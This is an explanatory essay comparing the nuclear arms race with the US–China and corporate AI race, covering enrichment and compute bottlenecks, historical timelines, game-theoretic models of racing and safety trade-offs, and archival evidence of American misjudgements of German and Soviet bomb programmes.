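# The nuclear arms race and the AI race compared: funding, rivalry, secrecy and restraint

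## The two races in outline

The nuclear arms race was the competition in atomic weapons that grew out of the Second World War and continued between the United States and the Soviet Union until the end of the Cold War. The AI race is the current competition among companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Researchers often compare the two. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI.

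Officials make the comparison too. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China called for a programme to acquire advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Money, secrecy, fear of a rival and the wish for national independence all push a race along, and the practical question is how much room they leave for anyone to slow down.

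### The bomb and its bottleneck

Isotopes are atoms of the same element that differ in weight because their nuclei hold different numbers of neutrons. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of the isotope uranium-235, the nucleus can split in two, a process called fission. The products have slightly less mass than the original nucleus and neutron, and the missing mass *m* is released as energy, following Einstein's formula *E = mc²*, where *c* is the speed of light. According to *The Atomic Bomb* (Nagamiya, 2026), each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts, while burning paper releases a few electronvolts per molecule.

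Each fission also releases neutrons, about 2.5 on average, and these can split further nuclei. If every neutron split a nucleus, one fission would lead to 2.5 in the next generation, about 6 in the one after that, and 2.5ⁿ after *n* generations. At that rate, about sixty generations would split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235. In practice, many neutrons escape through the surface or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. The chain reaction continues only if at least one neutron from each fission, on average, causes another, and the smallest quantity of material in which this happens is the critical mass. A bomb has to bring together more than a critical mass very fast, before the energy already released blows the material apart.

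By 1940 physicists understood a good deal of this, but they lacked the material. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, explains that it looked close to hopeless because the two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by a very slight difference in weight. One method pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter isotope crosses a little more readily. The Manhattan Project tried several methods at once at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) calculates that the Oak Ridge site took about 60% of the project's budget.

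Plutonium offered a way to avoid enriching uranium. In a reactor, which wartime scientists called a pile, lumps of natural uranium sit inside a material such as graphite that slows neutrons down. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 so readily that the chain reaction can continue despite the uranium-238. Some uranium-238 nuclei absorb neutrons and then decay in steps into plutonium-239, which chemists can extract because it is a different element. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining pile on 2 December 1942, with about 42 tonnes of uranium and 330 tonnes of graphite. Production reactors followed at Hanford in Washington State.

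The saving made the bomb harder to design, because plutonium would not work in the simple design that fires one piece of uranium into another. It needed implosion, in which shaped explosive charges squeeze the metal from all sides. Ord doubts that the Americans could have managed this in time without three experts, John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. Talent was therefore scarce as well as material, and money could not produce more of it within a few years.

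### The frontier model and its bottlenecks

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Developers train the model by feeding it examples, measuring its errors, and using an algorithm to adjust the weights so that the errors shrink, rather than by writing its rules by hand.

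The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pre-train the network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or correct answers to mathematical problems, which a computer can check. The newer "reasoning" models also work through intermediate steps before they answer, which takes extra computing with each use.

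Developers need chips because more computing power, or compute, lets them train larger networks on more data, and they have found that performance improves with both. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has improved by only about 49% a year since 2023, so developers have had to buy more chips and run them for longer. As a result, training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year.

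AI chips are concentrated in data centres, the largest of which now need nearly a gigawatt of power, roughly what a million American homes use. A site of that size takes about two years to build. The company xAI built its Colossus cluster of more than 100,000 chips in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* treats that as an exception.

Skilled people are scarce for a different reason: they can partly stand in for the hardware. According to an estimate that Bengio and colleagues cite, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. The Chinese company DeepSeek had limited access to the best American chips because of export controls, which are legal limits on selling a technology abroad. Even so, its V3 model needed only 2.788 million chip-hours for its final training run, a figure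 that Epoch AI reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. A cluster the size of Colossus could supply that many hours in little more than a day. (The figure leaves out the experiments that came before the final run, so it understates what DeepSeek needed.)

This makes compute a less strict constraint than enriched uranium. A country needs a full critical mass to make a bomb, but a company with a tenth less compute than its rival can still train a model that is, at worst, slightly weaker.

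### From fission to the first treaties

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence of fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely the work of the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The US government's first grant was $6,000, and it took another three years to commit seriously. The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 and employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *The Manhattan Project* by the Energy Department historians Fehner and Gosling (2012). The project tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, six and a half years after the news of fission.

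In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union refused. The Soviets tested their own bomb on 29 August 1949. Most American intelligence assessments had put that test at least three years away, as Masters and Baumgartner note in *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*. A committee of scientists advising the US government, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended more fission bombs but advised against the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that fuses light nuclei. The scientists were split, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950.

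The first American hydrogen device exploded in the Pacific on 1 November 1952 with hundreds of times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A Soviet one followed in 1955. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile able to reach the United States, and in October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missile bases in Cuba brought the two countries close to nuclear war. The first treaty came in 1963, when the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to stop nuclear weapons spreading to more countries, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed the first limits on their missiles and missile defences.

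### From ChatGPT to December 2026

AI research is decades old, but observers usually date the present race to November 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. Demand for chips rose sharply. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Governments reacted relatively quickly, meeting in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety. There they commissioned the series of scientific reports that Bengio and colleagues now write.

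OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Since then the top score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models that do not reason. It is less certain how much of the speed-up is due to reasoning, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the start of the speed-up to April 2024, months before those models came out. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Developers meanwhile turned to agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

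By the autumn of 2026, competitors were close behind the leading AI developers. The best open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, came from the Chinese firm Z.ai. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that its hacking skills matched those of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier (*Data Insights*). In November the largest known AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta was planning a site more than twice as large for January 2028.

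### Three contests under one name

A *race to be first* is a competition to reach a new capability before a rival does. Five powers attempted to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. Britain soon joined the American effort, and no other government committed nearly as much money as the United States. Companies in the AI race are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The American competitors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI's successor SpaceXAI, and the Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The test explosion in New Mexico was clear proof that a bomb had been built, but there is no agreed test for AGI, so companies could still dispute whether anyone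 had achieved it after one of them had.

A *build-up* starts once both sides have the capability and begin to compete in numbers and quality. The United States and the Soviet Union were the main competitors in the nuclear build-up, the classic arms race in which each side built weapons in response to the other. Nine states now hold an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The closest parallel in AI is the growth of computing capacity in the United States and China, along with the military uses both countries are developing.

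Much of the pressure to build up arms comes from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so that it responds in kind. In January 1967 President Johnson announced that the Soviet Union was building a system to shoot down incoming missiles. Even a defensive system like this can threaten the other side, because a country with a working one could strike first and then stop whatever its damaged enemy fired back, as the Nuclear Museum explains. The enemy therefore has good reason to build more missiles. The two governments resolved this particular problem with a 1972 treaty that limited each side to 200 interceptors, later 100, according to the Arms Control Association.

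*Commercial competition* for customers, staff and investors played almost no part in the nuclear race. DuPont built the Hanford reactors, but for the Army, and after the war Congress kept atomic research a government monopoly. In AI, companies do most of the building. Ord, writing in the month ChatGPT was released, expected future technologies to involve more companies than the bomb had, and hoped they would avoid its arms-race dynamic. He was right about the companies, but their rivalry may be no gentler, since a firm that fears losing customers has a reason to hurry even if no foreign government is chasing it.

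Companies are in the race because AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy as well as in war. The standard example of such a technology is electricity, which powers factories, hospitals and radar stations. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, but if it gave up frontier AI it would lose the commercial benefits along with the military ones. Restraint therefore requires a greater sacrifice with AI than with nuclear weapons. Because AI has such broad uses, most of the scholars Hatz reviewed prefer "technology race" to "arms race" for AI as a whole.

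The evidence on what drives these races and what has slowed them comes from mathematical models of racing, the archives of the nuclear rivals, official plans and budgets, records of secrets and leaks, and histories of countries that built their own bombs. It also comes from technical forecasts of danger, polls of the people building the technology, and the record of treaties and pauses.

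## What formal models of racing predict

A formal model represents the rivals in a race with a few quantities, such as how strongly each reacts to the other, and derives what follows. Its predictions are only as reliable as those quantities, but it shows which conditions make a race speed up, which let it settle, and the source of disagreements about racing.

### Richardson's equations for a build-up

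Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described a build-up between two hostile countries with a pair of equations:

*dx/dt = ay − mx + g*

*dy/dt = bx − ny + h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, measured for instance by yearly military spending, and *dx/dt* and *dy/dt* are the rates at which those levels change. The letter *a* stands for how strongly the first country reacts to the second one's arms, and *b* for how strongly the second reacts to the first's. The letters *m* and *n* stand for what Richardson called fatigue, the growing difficulty of adding more arms as a country's spending rises. He called *g* and *h* grievances, which would lead a country to arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

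The build-up levels off if *mn > ab*, that is, if fatigue outweighs reaction. When the two sides' arms differ by small amounts *u* and *v* from the levels at which neither side would change them, the grievances cancel out, which leaves *du/dt = av − mu* and *dv/dt = bu − nv*. If both gaps grow at the same rate *r*, then *(r + m)u = av* and *(r + n)v = bu*, and multiplying these equations gives *(r + m)(r + n) = ab*. The left side equals *mn* at *r* = 0 and increases as *r* rises from there. So if *mn* is smaller than *ab*, some positive growth rate satisfies the equation and the gaps widen without limit. If *mn* is larger, only negative rates satisfy it and every disturbance dies away.

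Two identical countries start with no arms and have grievances of 10 each, in billions of dollars. If the reaction coefficients are *a = b* = 1 and the fatigue coefficients are *m = n* = 2, *mn* is 4 and *ab* is 1. The countries' spending stays equal, so each equation reduces to *dx/dt* = 10 − *x*. Spending reaches 6.3 after one year and 9.5 after three, and it settles at 10. With the same grievances but reaction at 2 and fatigue at 1, the equation becomes *dx/dt* = 10 + *x*, and spending reaches 17 after one year, 191 after three and 1,474 after five. Settling a quarrel lowers the level at which a stable build-up levels off, but it does not stop a runaway build-up that has already begun.

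A third country can destabilize an arms race that would be stable between two. If every country has a fatigue of 1.5 and a reaction of 1 to each rival, spending by two countries levels off, because the product of their fatigues (2.25) exceeds the product of their reactions (1). With three countries, each reacts to two rivals, so its combined reaction of 2 exceeds its fatigue of 1.5 and spending grows without limit.

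Richardson described his equations as what people would do "if they did not stop to think", and the evidence for them is thin. He tested them on the spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its exponential growth as support. But the economist Ron Smith points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020) that spending can grow exponentially even if neither side reacts to the other, for domestic reasons such as the influence of an arms industry. Later researchers have found few pairs of countries whose spending follows stable equations of this type. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to do so from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

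For AI, computing capacity is the obvious thing to measure, but the size of the fatigue coefficient, *m*, is uncertain. Missiles earn nothing, so each one makes the next harder to afford, whereas fatigue may be weak as long as data centres bring in money from customers. Any slowdown would then have to come from shortages of chips and electricity, which the equations do not include.

### Racing to the precipice

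Rivals racing to be first also have to decide how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice, and several later models start from it.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone.

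A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, measures how much the team dislikes seeing the rival win. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams know each other's ability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake only by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard gains nothing by overtaking as long as *es* is no larger than Δ, so the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the laggard a reason to overtake is *s* = Δ/*e*.

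With enmity at 0.8, a leader who is ahead by 0.1 can maintain a safety level of only 0.125, which means an 87.5% chance of disaster. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety level of 0.4 and expect four times the payoff it would get from letting the leader win. A leader who is ahead by 0.6 can maintain a safety level of 0.75, which reduces the risk to 25%, and a lead of 0.8 or more eliminates it. Reducing enmity also lowers the risk, since at *e* = 0.2 a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.5.

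Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and abilities range from 0 to 2:

| Number of teams | Teams know no abilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

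The simplest case shows why extra teams are dangerous. A team that knows nothing and trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/µ*, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. The price is an extra disaster risk of *ε*, which matters only if the team was going to win anyway, and that happens one time in *n*. Setting the gain equal to the price gives *s = µ/(en)*. With more rivals, a team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness counts, while the temptation to cut corners stays the same. (There is an exception. If each team knows only its own ability, and ability matters much more than corner-cutting, a larger field can be safer because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win it.)

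Knowledge does harm because it lets teams work out when cutting corners would benefit them. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all abilities are public, two strong teams can discover that they are nearly level, and both then cut corners.

### Information and the certainty of the finish

In that model the higher score always wins. Research is rarely so predictable, and in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) make the outcome depend partly on chance. A state with a lead of *k* in score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*dk*)), where *d* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if *d* is 1 and a 99% chance if *d* is 50.

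This reverses part of the earlier result. In the worked example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of abilities makes the race safer than private knowledge when *d* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. At low *d*, luck matters a lot and cutting safety improves a state's chances only slightly, so even states that learn they are level have little reason to do it, and states that learn they are far apart compete less. At high *d*, small leads decide the outcome, so states that learn they are nearly tied cut safety to get ahead.

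Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the critical mass of uranium-235 ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody knew how much an extra month of effort would help. By 1942 the Americans could forecast the work fairly well, and they spent accordingly. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps early in a race and may hurt near the end. Their historical cases include the "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed they were behind. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because the researchers chose them and had no independent measure of *d*.

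In some racing models, the loser can also cause a disaster through its tests. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both are less careful. This version looks closer to AI, where several companies run powerful systems at once.

### When safer technology raises the risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found conditions in which better safety methods do harm. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the strongest version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The strongest version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a shared disaster. This danger ends when a state reaches the highest level of knowledge, at which the technology is safe.

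In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their strongest versions if each attempt carries a disaster risk below about 17%. Above about 20%, neither does so before the technology becomes safe. If engineers cut the risk from 21% to 16%, with the paper's other settings and one state starting ahead, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. It rises because the states now deploy versions they had previously held back, even though each deployment is safer. Once they are already deploying their strongest versions, further safety work reduces the total risk.

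Stafford and colleagues also argue that a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. If enmity is high and the trailing state has a reasonable chance of winning with what it already has, it takes the risk of using it. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the danger falls. The two models differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, whereas the states in Stafford's model can wait, and two evenly matched states can each hope to be first to the safe version.

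### Newer models, 2025–26

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which rivals deploy AGI even though each expects to lose by it. The payoffs, as restated in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), show why. *V* is the value of AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the loss from a disaster, *I* the cost of deploying, and *S* the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. The leader expects (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower expects *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*. The disaster term is the same for both, so however large it is, it does not affect the difference in payoff between going first and going second.

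If *V* = 100, *π* = 0.8, *D* = 1,000, *I* = 10 and *S* = 0.2, the leader expects to lose 146 and the follower 184. Each side would rather go first than follow, but both would be better off if neither went. This limits the result, because going first is attractive only to a side that expects the other to go.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a full stop to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate regardless of what they do. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing cannot last and they keep pace with safety knowledge. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria, so the same two firms could end up doing either.

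The risk may have to be uncomfortably high before firms slow down. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, but by 5% when both keep pace with safety, which advances at half the top speed. If the yearly risk of disaster from racing is constant, it must exceed 5% for keeping pace with safety to be worth more to the firms than racing. Over a decade, a 5% yearly risk adds up to about 40%. The threshold is this high because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to others would slow down sooner.

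Knowledge of a rival does harm in the 2013 model, where everyone chooses once, but it makes restraint possible in the newer model, where rivals can watch each other and react. If firms can hide new capabilities for a time, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, and pacing becomes harder to sustain. AI companies release models every few months and can change course between releases, so the newer model's assumption seems to fit them better.

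### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against an American race with China to superintelligence, starting from the premise usually used to justify one, that whoever gets superintelligence first will dominate everyone else militarily. The paper assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, enough to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that governments know this and care most about survival.

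If so, a rival has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds, or to steal from it. If the project survives, its owners must control a system that can defeat the armed forces of great powers. They will probably have had little time to learn how, since only very rapid progress would create such a large lead. If they do control it, a few people will hold power that no court or legislature can check, which is hard to reconcile with racing to defend democracy.

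Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table matches the argument only if the column player's payoff is read first.) If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing. With these payoffs, restraint is better whenever *p* exceeds one in nine, so even poor verification would be enough.

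This result depends heavily on valuing a win at 2, though. For a government that thinks it could win safely and use the victory well, the value might be 9, and the trust required would rise from 11% to 50%. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough. The case for restraint therefore depends on how bad it would be to win, and the three dangers are not equally strong reasons to think it would be bad. The danger of war is real but uncertain: from 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the bomb, and neither side attacked the other to settle the matter. The danger to democracy may not trouble the leaders who would hold the new power. Loss of control is the strongest reason because it would hurt the winner too, but it will not sway governments that think it unlikely.

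*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure. The paper leaves disaster out of the formula because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a prospective one. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, fear of a rival also leads to racing. American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they fear both outcomes equally, they will race, but inspections that lowered the chance of China building it below 10% would reverse the decision.

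Katzke and Futerman think such inspections would work because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make inspection harder. Another difficulty is that companies already build enormous data centres for ordinary customers, and a photograph of the roof does not show what the chips inside are training. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are also wary of racing, but they observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. They are more hopeful about China's intentions, judging that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

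The trap therefore applies to a government that believes in both the decisive advantage and the serious danger. Such governments don't need altruism to hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could bring countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A government that believes only in the advantage will race, and its rival, knowing this, has less reason to wait.

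### A race played by people

All these results assume players who calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with human players. Participants played in pairs, and each chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

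Choosing Unsafe also earned more immediately. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play the same game and found their play more extreme than people's. It reports that a player who chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent earned 2.4, while the opponent earned 0.6. Two Safe players earned 1 each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100. However, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. The probability of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

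Whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90% made no detectable difference to players' choices, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. The opponent's previous choice did. In the main analysis, of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of an Unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

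The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both sides had just played Safe, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers also looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the result. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the game shows how people respond to a rival's recklessness but not whether they would hold back to avoid a disaster that both would share.

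Officials and experts have also played less formal games that resemble military exercises. Katzke and Futerman cite one about a race to radically transformative AI in which the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Such games include options that the equations leave out, such as sabotage, but their results depend heavily on who plays.

### Which assumptions fit the bomb, and which fit AI

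Models of a race to be first fit the wartime bomb in some respects. There were few serious competitors, the finish was unmistakable, and the Americans had little idea how far Germany had got, which makes it a case of private information. The models fit the prize less well, because in Armstrong's model the winner takes everything, whereas the first atomic power lost its monopoly and entered an arms build-up. Richardson's equations describe that later stage better, at least in how the two sides reacted to each other, but they don't account for treaties or for leaders who change course.

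The AI race has more competitors than the nuclear race did, and its leaders are months rather than years apart. Small leads are the dangerous case in Armstrong's model. Competitors know only part of what their rivals can do, because anyone can test a released model but outsiders can only guess at what a company is running internally. The assumption that safety always slows development is too simple for AI, because some of the training that makes a model less harmful also makes it more useful to customers. Without an agreed finish line, decisiveness may be low, in which case the formal models predict that rivals have less reason to cut corners.

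Formal models take the probability of disaster, the value of winning and the degree of enmity as given, but these are what advocates and opponents of racing dispute. Better estimates would help, but in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range even perfect estimates would not determine the outcome, because the same payoffs support both racing and restraint. The outcome then depends on what each side expects the other to do. Surviving documents record what the nuclear rivals expected of each other.

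## What the archives show about the nuclear rivals

In the formal models, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Historians can now compare what American leaders expected of their nuclear rivals with what those rivals were actually doing. American leaders overestimated the German bomb project, underestimated the Soviet one, and then overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles.

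### Racing Germany, 1939–45

At first the fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Germans had discovered fission, and Ord notes that the German war office started a secret nuclear project in April 1939, days after a French team published evidence that a chain reaction was possible. In August, Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt that said scientists would almost certainly achieve such a reaction in the immediate future. Later, according to HistoryNet, Allied commandos and bombers damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for reactors, and the Germans quickly rebuilt it.

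The letter won Roosevelt's support but very little money. The work went to a badly run committee under a government physicist, Lyman Briggs. Meanwhile, scientists in Britain worked out that a bomb needed fast neutrons, which the Americans had missed. Physicists had first thought of using slow neutrons, as in a reactor, but in a bomb the heat would drive the uranium apart before much of it had split. In 1941, Britain's MAUD committee made the case for building a bomb and sent its report to Briggs, who filed it away without showing it to his scientists.

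Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence, an influential physicist at Berkeley, about the British results, and both men pressed the case in Washington. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme on 9 October 1941, according to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022). Fear of Germany had existed since 1939, but the convincing argument that a bomb would work was new.

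American fears peaked in the summer of 1942. In June Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, wrote to his superior Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that a capable rival had done everything it could. This assumption also strengthened the case for a faster programme at his own laboratory.

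According to Belfield, Hitler decided against a bomb programme in the same month. German officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* puts the decision a little later, by the end of 1942. German research continued on a small scale and never became an industrial project.

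The Germans misjudged their rivals too. In 1945 the Allies held the leading German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, where they heard the news of Hiroshima. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how the scientists, who had believed they were far ahead, at first refused to accept it. Then they offered the flattering explanation that they had chosen not to build a bomb so that Hitler would not win. Germany stayed out of the race partly because its experts did not believe anyone could build a bomb in time.

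British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress. The British could follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's most prominent nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while reports of German raw materials remained unexplained. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told congressmen that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

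In November 1944 Alsos, an American team following the advancing armies, searched German papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. The Manhattan Project did not slow down. Japan had become the target, although CERN Courier notes that everyone at Los Alamos knew Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb.

Few scientists there questioned whether to continue. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British team, left before Christmas. He explained, in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), that he had stayed because the Germans might still have found a shortcut, and resigned once he learned they had given up long before. Belfield describes him as the only scientist to resign. The authorities told him not to discuss his reasons, according to an interview record held by Digital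 Commonwealth.

### The Soviet bomb comes early

The Americans made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Steury (2005) observes that their forecasts became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946, analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* of July 1948 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as only a remote possibility. Analysts repeated that forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

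The main cause was a mistake about Soviet access to uranium. Britain and the United States had taken control of most of the high-grade ore outside the Soviet Union and restricted exports of processing equipment. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little ore at home. Analysts therefore expected a shortage of ore to limit the Soviet program, and they were confident that the Soviets' supply had been cut off.

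The analysts also had evidence that they were wrong. Early in 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Chemists can use calcium of that purity to extract uranium metal from ore, and the quantity suggested that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium a month. Known Soviet ore reserves could not support that much production, so the analysts trusted the reserve figure and played down the calcium report. In fact the Soviets were mining poorer ore in the Urals.

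The analysts had also based their estimate on the pace of the American project. They counted forward at that pace from the point they thought the Soviets had reached, and got January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. This left out what the Soviets had gained from spying and from knowing that a bomb would work. A government could make a similar mistake with AI if it judged a rival's progress by the chips the rival can legally buy. It would miss better algorithms and any chips the rival had obtained in other ways.

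At the end of the war most American atomic scientists had made a better forecast, guessing that the Soviets would need four or five years to build a bomb. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, points this out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). By 1949 many officials had forgotten the scientists' estimate or had never heard it, so the test came as a shock.

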